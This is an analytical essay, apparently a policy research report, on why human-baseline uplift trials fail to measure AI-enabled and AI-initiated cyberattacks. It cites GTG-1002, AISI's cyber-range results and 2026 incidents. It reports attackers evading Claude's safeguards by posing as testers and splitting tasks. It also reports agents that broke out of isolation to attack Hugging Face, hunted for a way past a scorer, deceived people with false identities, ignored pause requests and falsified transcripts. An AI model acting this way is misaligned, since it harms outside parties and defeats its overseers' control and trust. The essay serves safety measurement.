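In a delegated attack, a person still wants the attack to happen, so researchers can define a control group of people with the same aim and no AI agent. A trial could give the agent to a random half of the participants and compare success rates as usual. But if the agent does nearly all of the work, the participants' skill mainly affects the control group's results, so the trial mostly compares the agent's skill with that of unaided people.

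### One agent, several uplifts

Let p_t be the chance that someone in actor tier t succeeds without the agent. Suppose that a person who has the agent only types an order and waits. The agent then succeeds with probability q, whoever typed the order. The average outcome with the agent is q in every tier, and the average outcome without it is p_t, so for tier t

treatment effect = q − p_t, and risk ratio = q / p_t.

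Here are the results for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, with invented success rates for three tiers:

| Tier | Without the agent (p_t) | With the agent (q) | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 30% | 29 points | 30 |
| Technical user | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Expert | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 1.2 |

The agent does the same thing in every row. The ratio falls from 30 to 1.2 only because the people differ. Subtracting the expert's gain from the novice's makes this plain:

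(q − p_novice) − (q − p_expert) = p_expert − p_novice = 24 points.

The q cancels out of the gap between the two gains. An agent twice as good would raise everyone's success rate to 60%, but the gap would still be 24 points. A finding that AI helps novices far more than experts can therefore be true and still give no information about the AI.

The quantity q measures how dangerous a person with the agent is, and it is the same for the novice and the expert. The control group's result, p_t, shows how much of that danger would remain if the person lost access to the agent.

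Researchers can also estimate q more easily than p_t, because they can run the agent many times but have to recruit people to estimate p_t. When very few people succeed unaided, the ratio remains unstable even if researchers know q precisely.

The formula can also give a negative number. An expert who succeeds 50% of the time would lose 20 points by handing the job to this agent. A sensible attacker who had the choice wouldn't do that, so their gain is q − p_t or zero, whichever is larger. The expert might also let the agent try first and take over if it fails. If the two attempts are independent and the agent's failure doesn't alert anyone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. The expert therefore gains 15 points, even though the agent is less likely to succeed than the expert.

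### The GTG-1002 campaign

Real attackers have done more than give an AI an order and wait. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025.

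The group's operators chose the targets. They told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Software that the group had built then split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and assigned them to copies of the model. The operators stepped in at a few points, such as to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in, and to decide which data to take.

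Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but doesn't explain what counts as a unit of work. In one of its two worked examples, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the ranges were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people contributed about 4 or 5% of the time, compared with the 10 to 20% of the work that the estimate leaves to them. Their time included the decisions to proceed, so neither percentage measures how much the attack depended on people.

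Some researchers have urged caution about the case because outsiders have validated little of it, according to the certification company AI CERTs. That caution is reasonable, since Anthropic names no victims and published no technical traces of the attack that other security teams could check. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study how to detect attacks by AI agents, cite the same 80 to 90%, but they took it from Anthropic, so their citation adds little support. The attackers also relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, so some of the automation would have been possible without a language model. The high rate of requests shows that nobody typed them one by one, but it doesn't show how good the model's decisions were.

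Uplift depends on what the group would have done without the model, so even an exact figure for the model's share of the work in the actual attack wouldn't measure it. A well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations with its own staff, in which case the model mainly saved labour. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work of each operation, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. A trial that gives every participant one target would not measure this gain.

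### When the person's skill still matters

The probability q is the same for everyone only if the person adds nothing after giving the order. A skilled person may be able to direct the agent better. Help Net Security reports that AISI acknowledges a human steering the agent might have improved the results of its latest hacking test. Suppose an expert's guidance raises the agent's success rate from 30% to 60%, and a novice's guidance makes no difference. By this measure, the expert now benefits more, gaining 35 points to the novice's 29. A novice who interferes might even lower the rate, since models working alone often outscored the novices who consulted them in Zhang and colleagues' written tests.

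Skill also affects the choice of target. Suppose an agent can break into 60% of weakly defended companies but only 5% of well-defended ones, and one company in ten is weakly defended. A novice who picks at random succeeds 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5% of the time. An expert who can recognise the weak companies succeeds 60% of the time with the same agent. A test on a single simulated network can't detect this difference because everyone attacks the same target.

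The person may also matter when the AI makes mistakes. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An expert would probably spot such mistakes sooner than a novice. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the problem is fading quickly. In 2025, reports of invented flaws flooded the programmes that pay people to report software vulnerabilities. They write that by 2026 the problem seemed to have gone, and that the open-source project Curl was receiving more reports of genuine flaws than before AI. This evidence is indirect, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

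Finally, the person may have to do a part of the job that the agent doesn't do, such as getting around a model's safeguards or gaining a first foothold in the network. If someone in tier t manages that part with probability s_t, and the agent then does the rest with probability q, then

chance of success with the agent = s_t × q.

If s_t is 10% for the novice and 90% for the expert, and q is still 30%, the novice succeeds 3% of the time and the expert 27%. Each gains 2 points over working alone, whereas the novice gained 29 points and the expert 5 when the agent did everything. The remaining human work can determine the result even if it takes only a few minutes.

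### What misuse records show about skill

Anthropic's records of misuse offer some evidence on whether skill still matters. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe the company's analysis of 832 banned accounts. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, 35 for how much the model could contribute and 30 for the harm done or possible. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest.

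We would expect this if agents were making skill less important, but it is weak evidence. Claude itself graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools. The score also measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack worked. Guru and colleagues added the score's three parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one part was missing. For example, if an inexperienced user with no harmful intent accidentally produced a working attack tool, multiplying would give a risk score of zero.

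The number of techniques a person used correlated just as weakly with the score, at 0.27. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and the median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked its techniques together, which a study that measured uplift one technique at a time would miss. If a model helped two people equally with each of 30 techniques, but only one of them had an agent that could combine the techniques, the study would measure the same uplift for both.

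Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which an individual activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims. Anthropic believes that a year earlier each campaign would have needed many skilled people. It says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that reproduces much of the group's system. Building such software was once a skill in itself. Anthropic's investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication.

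If q hardly depended on the tier, attacks by different tiers would look alike in this way. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so people who gave an agent the same kind of order and failed are probably missing. In most of the operations, people also still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it. This is the right comparison, but all the attacks in the collection used AI, so we can't use them alone to measure how much harm the attackers would have caused without it.

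### A 32-step attack without a control group

AISI's tests have the opposite gap, because they measure what an agent can do under controlled conditions but have no human participants. In the best known, The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected database in a simulated company network with about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

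AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports better results for a later version of the same model. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, up from the two reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

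AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the hardened network whose router fault helped two OpenAI models. It has no planted route in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
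|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

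These are estimates of q, and the ones based on ten attempts are rough. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 26% and 88%, and three in ten are consistent with a rate between about 7% and 65%. Twelve successes in twelve imply a rate of at least 73%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on Zero Energy is close to 100%, the uplift is close to 100% − p_t, and almost all of the uncertainty in it comes from the human success rate, p_t.

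The only human figure for The Last Ones is AISI's estimate that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its shorter hacking tasks, but the 20-hour figure is a judgement. Even an accurate time would not give p_t, because someone who needs 20 hours will succeed in a study that allows 40 hours and fail in one that allows eight, and a novice may never succeed.

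The estimate is more useful for comparing costs. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Neither model completed the attack, but if a model with the same running cost succeeded 30% of the time, each success would cost $85 / 0.3, or about $283, on average. An expert paid an assumed $100 an hour for 20 hours would cost $2,000. The agent would therefore cut the cost of a successful attack by about 86%, even though q − p_t would be negative because the agent would be less reliable than an expert who always succeeds.

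Subtracting RAND's human results from AISI's would be a mistake, because the gap between them combines several differences. Almost everyone in RAND's trial failed the harder attack chains, but they were attacking different systems from those in the Zero Energy test, and participants with AI used chatbots from August 2025 with safeguards on. The Zero Energy test used much newer models, which worked as agents with their safeguards off.

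RAND's follow-up, in which an agent solved the trial's challenges, is a closer comparison because the tasks were the same, although the models were newer. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve the challenges. If so, q on these tasks is about the same for novices and experts, and close to 100%. They also note that such tests leave out the help that AI gives defenders.

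A high q in a simulation may not carry over to real companies. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Help Net Security also quotes him as saying it is "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

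### When the alternative is another agent

So far the person in the control group has had no agent. That is becoming less realistic, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. Across its hacking tests, AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027.

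If a developer withholds a new agent, attackers can use an older one or do the work themselves, whichever is better. With q_old as the older agent's success rate, the gain from the new agent is

q_new − (the larger of p_t and q_old).

The novice and expert from the first example would gain this much from a new agent that succeeds 30% of the time:

| | No other agent | Older agent succeeds 10% of the time | Older agent succeeds 26% of the time |
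|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (1% alone) | 29 points | 20 points | 4 points |
| Expert (25% alone) | 5 points | 5 points | 4 points |

In the last column, the older agent is better than both people, so p_t no longer affects the result. Everyone gains the same 4 points, and the result compares two AI systems. Human participants would add nothing to this comparison unless their skill changed how well either agent worked.

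A novice with either agent is at least 26 times as likely to succeed as a novice with neither, so a small gain over the older agent doesn't mean that the new one is harmless.

### Why biology is different

An agent can take over a whole attack only if software can do every stage, as it often can in hacking. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that a cyberattack can be entirely digital, so AI agents could in theory carry one out without human involvement. By contrast, he lists humans as the source of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and describes AI's role in a biological attack mainly as making some of the steps easier for a person. Chin classifies these risks without measuring them, but the laboratory evidence supports his classification.

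People still do most of the physical work in biology, even when a model makes many of the decisions. In an experiment that OpenAI published in December 2025, GPT-5 proposed changes to a common, harmless laboratory procedure. Human scientists carried out the changes at the bench and gave the model the results, which it used to propose further changes.

In the formula s_t × q, the physical work belongs to s_t. If a model plans perfectly, so that q is 100%, but only 5% of novices can do the laboratory work, then at most 5% of novices will succeed. The model can only help further by raising s_t, which means coaching people through the practical work.

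A conventional uplift trial measures this kind of help. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants had to do the work themselves, and about 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks. A similarly low success rate in a hacking trial with chatbots would be much less reassuring, because another user could hand the whole job to an agent. The same could happen in biology if robots or outside laboratories took over the practical work. Success would then depend less on the skill of the person who gave the order and more on whether anyone at those laboratories checked what they were making.

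## What is the comparison when no person intended the attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and OpenAI didn't connect them with the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. The agents initiated the attack themselves, so there is no human attacker to compare them with.

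### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve data called a "flag" as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It had also meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

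The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the attacking agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and reached a limited amount of internal data.

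It is less clear why the models attacked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's explanation fits better with OpenAI's own report that most of the agents already had the flag. They had read that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way and were looking for a way past that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

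METR's conclusion also has a weakness, because the investigators had far more text than they could read and relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while.

Impossible tasks clearly played a part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. How often agents attack outsiders therefore depends on the tasks they are given as well as on the model.

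An AI can initiate an attack without malice. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be true. METR found that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to be useful to the other agents.

### AISI's incident and its simulation

AISI had a similar experience later the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs of seven models on simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting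 harm.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine of the ten runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These shares are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but this is only mildly reassuring, since there would be about a one-in-ten chance of that result even if their true rate were 5%.

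AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. The conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why the share was so much higher for one model than for the rest. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and that it has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

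AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that tampers with software other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 48, which would fit both percentages (14 and 3 runs), the true rate for GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from about 17% to 44%. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

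Researchers have reported all of these results as counts, rates per run or comparisons between models, and nobody has reported them as uplift. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's proposed questions for such incidents cover the conditions, the agents' reasoning, the role of training and whether the agents might have done something worse. They do not include what a person would have managed without the AI.

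A rate per run still needs a denominator, and the choice can change the rate greatly. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were about 58% of those on the message board, but a few per cent at most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. After its own models had exceeded the limits set for them in security tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is fewer than one incident per two million transcripts, but all four came from tests built by a single partner, in which Claude was supposed to carry out attacks and a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The rate among runs like those must have been far higher.

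### The rate without the AI is zero

Let r be the share of runs in which an agent starts an attack that nobody intended. Take the agent away and there is no run, so the rate of attacks that it starts is zero. The two usual measures of uplift become

difference = r − 0 = r, and risk ratio = r / 0, which is undefined.

When nobody in a trial's control group succeeds, the 0% success rate is an estimate, and a larger group might have a rate of 1% or 2%. For attacks that no person intended, the control group's rate is zero by definition, so adding participants would not change it. Dividing the agent's rate by zero gives no defined ratio, whether the agent starts an attack in a third of its runs or in one run in a million. The difference between the two rates does distinguish these cases, but it equals the agent's own rate, which researchers could measure without recruiting anyone.

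Parts of this argument have been published, including Murray and colleagues' remark that loss-of-control scenarios lack a baseline in the usual sense. AISI's incident report makes the broader point that harm may come from agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing a model. The conclusions about the difference and the ratio, and the comparisons with people below, are inferences from the definitions, not published findings.

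The ratio can be calculated again when two models are compared. GPT-6 Astra's rate in the simulation was about 4.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol (29.2 / 6.3). This ratio measures how much more often one model attacks than the other. Although it resembles a risk ratio from an uplift trial, it doesn't reflect an increase in anyone's ability. With GPT-5.5 as the comparison, the ratio is again undefined.

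### Which person would stand in for the agent?

A researcher who wants a human baseline for an AI-initiated attack has to put a person where the agent was, and there are several people to choose from. Suppose, to take invented figures, that an agent breaks into an outside organisation in one of every 1,000 jobs:

| Stand-in | Rate for the person | Agent's rate divided by the person's | What the comparison answers |
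|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile hacker | 50 break-ins per 1,000 attempts | 0.02 | Is the agent as dangerous as someone who is trying to do harm? |
| Authorised security tester | 1 per 10,000 jobs | 10 | Does the agent respect the limits of an assignment? |
| Ordinary employee | 1 per million jobs | 1,000 | Is the agent safe to give routine work to? |

The same agent looks harmless compared with the hacker but alarming compared with the employee. None of the three figures is more correct than the others, so a report that gave only "the human baseline" would leave out the most important choice, which is whom the agent is compared with.

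Testers already compare agents to a hostile hacker, at least implicitly. AISI gave its agents open internet access because it wanted conditions that reflect "what a capable human attacker could do". That makes sense for a test of ability, but a human attacker has already decided to attack, so the comparison doesn't address whether the agent would. Matching an attacker's conditions also gave the agents the means to reach real people, although AISI had not meant them to.

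An authorised tester's job is closer to the one the agents had. Companies hire these testers to break into their networks under an agreement about what they may touch. OpenAI says that AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. A professional would hardly need to be told that deceiving strangers was off limits. The comparison would therefore measure how well an agent follows unwritten rules, which is worth knowing but has little to do with hacking skill.

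Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation. In the later simulation, AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested permission. It is hard to say how a human tester would have responded to the same reply, so a study that used testers as its baseline would have to test this.

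Most agents will do ordinary office work, and the natural comparison for them is an employee. OpenAI's technical report describes an early case from training in May 2026. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to break into an internal software service to get the files, and failed. An office worker who couldn't open the files would normally tell somebody. The case shows that a model can attempt a break-in during a task unrelated to security, but a single case from training doesn't show how often this happens.

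### Trials settle the intention in advance

The chance that a run ends in a successful attack is a product of two terms:

P(attack succeeds) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Everyone in an uplift trial is told to attempt the task, so the probability of an attempt is 1 in both groups, and any difference between the groups comes from the probability that an attempt succeeds. For an attack initiated by an AI system, though, the probability of an attempt is the uncertain one.

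Two invented models show how far apart the answers can be:

| | Chance of an attempt per run | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successful attacks in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01% | 80% | 8 |
| Model B | 1% | 20% | 200 |

Model A is four times as likely as Model B to carry out an attack that a person orders, but Model B causes 25 times as many successful attacks when nobody orders one. A developer that tested both models only by telling them to attack would put its strictest controls on Model A, which is the wrong choice for attacks that nobody ordered. The last column also depends on the number of runs, so attack volume matters here as it does for delegated attacks.

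AISI similarly distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the opportunity. AISI considers the latter a significantly harder problem. One difficulty is that rare behaviour takes many runs to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a model starts attacks in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent runs with no attacks.

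Realism is another difficulty, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave better than usual because it is being observed, or worse because it treats the targets as fictional. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false. AISI is uncertain how far its agents acted on the belief that the scenario was fictional.

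In Anthropic's incidents, the testers wanted Claude to attack something, but not a real company, so the attacks on real systems were AI-initiated. However, Claude believed it was attacking test targets, and a configuration error by someone else had exposed it to real ones. The Hugging Face incident was closer to a deliberate attack, because the agents knew that they were attacking an outside company. Counting both kinds of incident together would produce a rate that mixes configuration errors with the agents' own choices. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's test "genie behavior". The term fits, because the agent pursues a person's wish in a way that the person would not have wanted.

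Researchers could run an uplift trial without telling participants to carry out an attack. They could give people a frustrating task, with or without an AI model, and count how many try something illegal. This would show whether access to the model makes people more likely to attempt an attack, but not whether an AI agent working alone would start one.

### An uneven attacker

Even if researchers chose a hostile hacker as the stand-in, they would still have to decide how skilled that hacker should be. Actor tiers are based on the assumption that abilities occur together. Someone who can discover an unknown flaw in commercial software usually also plans well, understands the target and knows when to stop.

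The agents in the Hugging Face attack had only part of that bundle. They found and combined several previously unknown flaws, which is expert work, but they also kept attacking for days to get past a check that didn't exist. One agent stopped after noting in its reasoning that it had permission to attack only its assigned target. Another agent then sent it a "go" message with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how easily the agents adopted goals from one another. Agents also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

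The agents were closer in number to a state team than to a criminal gang. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, in part because some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others. An expert tier would overestimate such an attacker's judgement, a novice tier would badly underestimate its technical skill, and an average of the two would get both wrong.

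Tiers also carry assumptions about motive and targets. Risk analysts expect criminals to seek money and states to seek secrets. Agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about a test. An analyst who began with a list of likely attackers and their aims would have had little reason to consider it a target.

### Is the world without the AI a good enough comparison?

A defender of uplift could accept everything so far and answer that zero is a valid baseline. Without the agents, there would have been no attack by them on Hugging Face, so the causal effect is r. That effect has a clear meaning, and a difference is as legitimate a measure as a ratio.

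An attack that an AI agent initiates still has a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agent. This doesn't justify using a human baseline, because the control condition contains no people and the calculation therefore doesn't depend on human ability.

Zero is also often the wrong counterfactual for a real decision, because customers who can't get a new model will probably use an older one, just as attackers would. The relevant quantity is then

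r_new − r_old,

which in AISI's simulation is 29.2 − 6.3 = 22.9 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol. Once again the comparison is between two AI systems.

Counting break-ins of every origin would restore a human baseline. Suppose that human criminals break into a company twice a year and AI agents add one unintended break-in. The total rises from 2 to 3, a ratio of 1.5. This ratio is useful to a company setting its security budget, but it is a poor measure of the AI, because the same agents would produce a ratio of 1.1 at a company with ten human break-ins a year and no ratio at all at a company with none. An uplift trial also wouldn't supply this ratio, since the human baseline comes from crime records.

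### Could misconduct by staff serve as the baseline?

If an agent does a job that an employee would otherwise do, the counterfactual includes any harm the employee would have done. Employees steal data, abuse their passwords and occasionally sabotage their employers. An agent that did these things half as often would make the company safer, even if its incidents looked bad in the news.

I find this the most persuasive of the objections, because it fits the decision a company makes when it replaces a person with an agent. It also corrects the habit of judging agents against perfection. The comparison is sound in principle, but it has three problems in practice.

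Rates of employee misconduct and AI attacks are measured in different units. Employers might count offences per employee per year, while testers count attacks per run, and a run may last a few minutes or two days. Comparing them would require converting both into a rate per comparable piece of work. Employers also never find out about some misconduct, whereas agents usually leave a transcript. Transcripts are not fully reliable, though, since METR found falsified entries in about 7% of those it examined, all of them apparently small tests.

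The third problem, which would remain even with perfect records, is that copies of an agent may misbehave together, while people mostly misbehave separately. If 1,000 employees act independently and each has a 0.1% chance of committing an offence in a given year, the expected number of offences is one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If 1,000 copies of an agent have the same individual rate but always act alike, the expected number is still one, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 attack at once.

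Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, and the Hugging Face attack was close to the second. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Equal average rates of misconduct would hide this difference, so a staff baseline would also need a measure of how far misconduct spreads.

A comparison with this kind of baseline would also not measure uplift. It would assess conduct, while the human baseline in an uplift study measures ability. A company could find that an agent behaves better than its staff without learning how much the agent would help a criminal.

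### Attacks that need human hands

The 2026 incidents all took place on computers. A biological or chemical attack requires someone to handle materials, so one might argue that these attacks will always involve a person and that human baselines will still apply in the domains where the harm could be greatest.

This is largely right for now, because the laboratory work that most novices could not complete in Hong and colleagues' trial would also limit an agent's plan.

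The person who does the physical work need not be the person who intends the attack. In AISI's incident, an agent tried to trick real people into helping it, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. If an agent got a worker or a company to carry out a harmless-looking part of a harmful plan, people would do the physical work without anyone intending the attack. A trial could still measure how reliably people complete the physical step, but it would also have to measure whether they notice that something is wrong. Participants in current trials can't show this because the researchers have told them what they are doing.

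The maintainer who refused the malicious code is a hopeful example, although AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The objection limits the argument to attacks that software can complete alone, so human trials still have a role where people are needed. The trials still don't show whether an agent would start an attack.

### Attacks that AI prevents

A baseline of zero also leaves out the benefits of AI. A model that sometimes attacks outsiders may also find flaws before criminals do, so there may be more break-ins without it. Misconduct can also lead to repairs. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in one piece of software, and OpenAI reported it to the developer in early July, before the Hugging Face attack.

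Suppose a company's customers suffer 50 break-ins a year without a model. With it, defenders prevent 10 of these, but agents cause three that nobody intended. The total is then 50 − 10 + 3 = 43, so withdrawing the model would raise it to 50.

That is a good reason not to treat r as the whole effect of a model on security, but it does not justify reporting only the net figure. A developer that contained its agents properly could keep the benefit of the 10 prevented attacks and avoid the three new ones, for a total of 40, but the net improvement from 50 to 43 does not show this. The people who benefit may also not be the people whose systems the agents attack. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

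Uplift trials don't count prevented attacks either. If leaving out this benefit rules out the rate of unintended attacks as a measure, it also rules out the success rates of would-be attackers.

### How much of the claim survives?

The claim that human baselines don't fit attacks carried out by AI systems is too broad. An AI-initiated attack has a valid counterfactual, people can serve as a standard for an agent's conduct, and human skill still matters wherever an attack needs physical work. The narrower claim that survives all four objections is that an uplift trial, however large, can't estimate the chance that an AI agent will decide to start an attack, because the researchers make that decision for every participant. A reassuring result from such a trial is therefore no evidence of safety against AI-initiated attacks, which need their own measures.

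The two dangers can also occur in one operation. Suppose a criminal orders an agent to break into one company, and the agent also breaks into a second on its own initiative. A trial could help estimate how much the agent improved the criminal's chances against the first company. The criminal's skill is irrelevant to the second break-in, so the useful figure there is how often agents with such orders go beyond them. The 2026 tests have only begun to measure that.

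## Which reference points do company thresholds and laws use?

Developers and legislators wrote their rules before anyone had measured how often AI agents go beyond their orders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. These policies typically contain thresholds, levels of capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Every threshold needs a reference point, such as the tools people already have or the time a skilled person takes to do a task. The choice of reference point determines whether a developer has to recruit people to find out if a model has reached the threshold.

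### Help beyond public tools

Some thresholds closely resemble the question that an uplift study tests. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It promises to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model at this level.

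Anthropic's policy of October 2024 also used a fixed reference point, roughly the web as it was in 2023. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising with each new model. A 2021 baseline also predates ChatGPT and AI summaries in search results, though some developers could already use GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and biologists had AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The trouble with a frozen baseline is that nobody can now run the control group. Researchers would have to rebuild the web of 2021 without any later papers, videos or forum posts, and find participants who had learned nothing from them. Hong and colleagues' firewalls kept AI tools out of their control group in 2025, but not four years of new web pages. A developer therefore has to add an estimate to a measurement:

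gain over 2021 = (result with the model − result with today's web) + (result with today's web − result with the tools of 2021).

A trial can measure the first bracket, but the second is a guess. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with a model and 12% with today's web, and experts guess that 8% would have succeeded in 2021. The gain over 2021 is then 12 percentage points. The trial measured eight of them, and the other four depend on the experts' guess. As the web improves, the guessed part becomes a larger share of the total.

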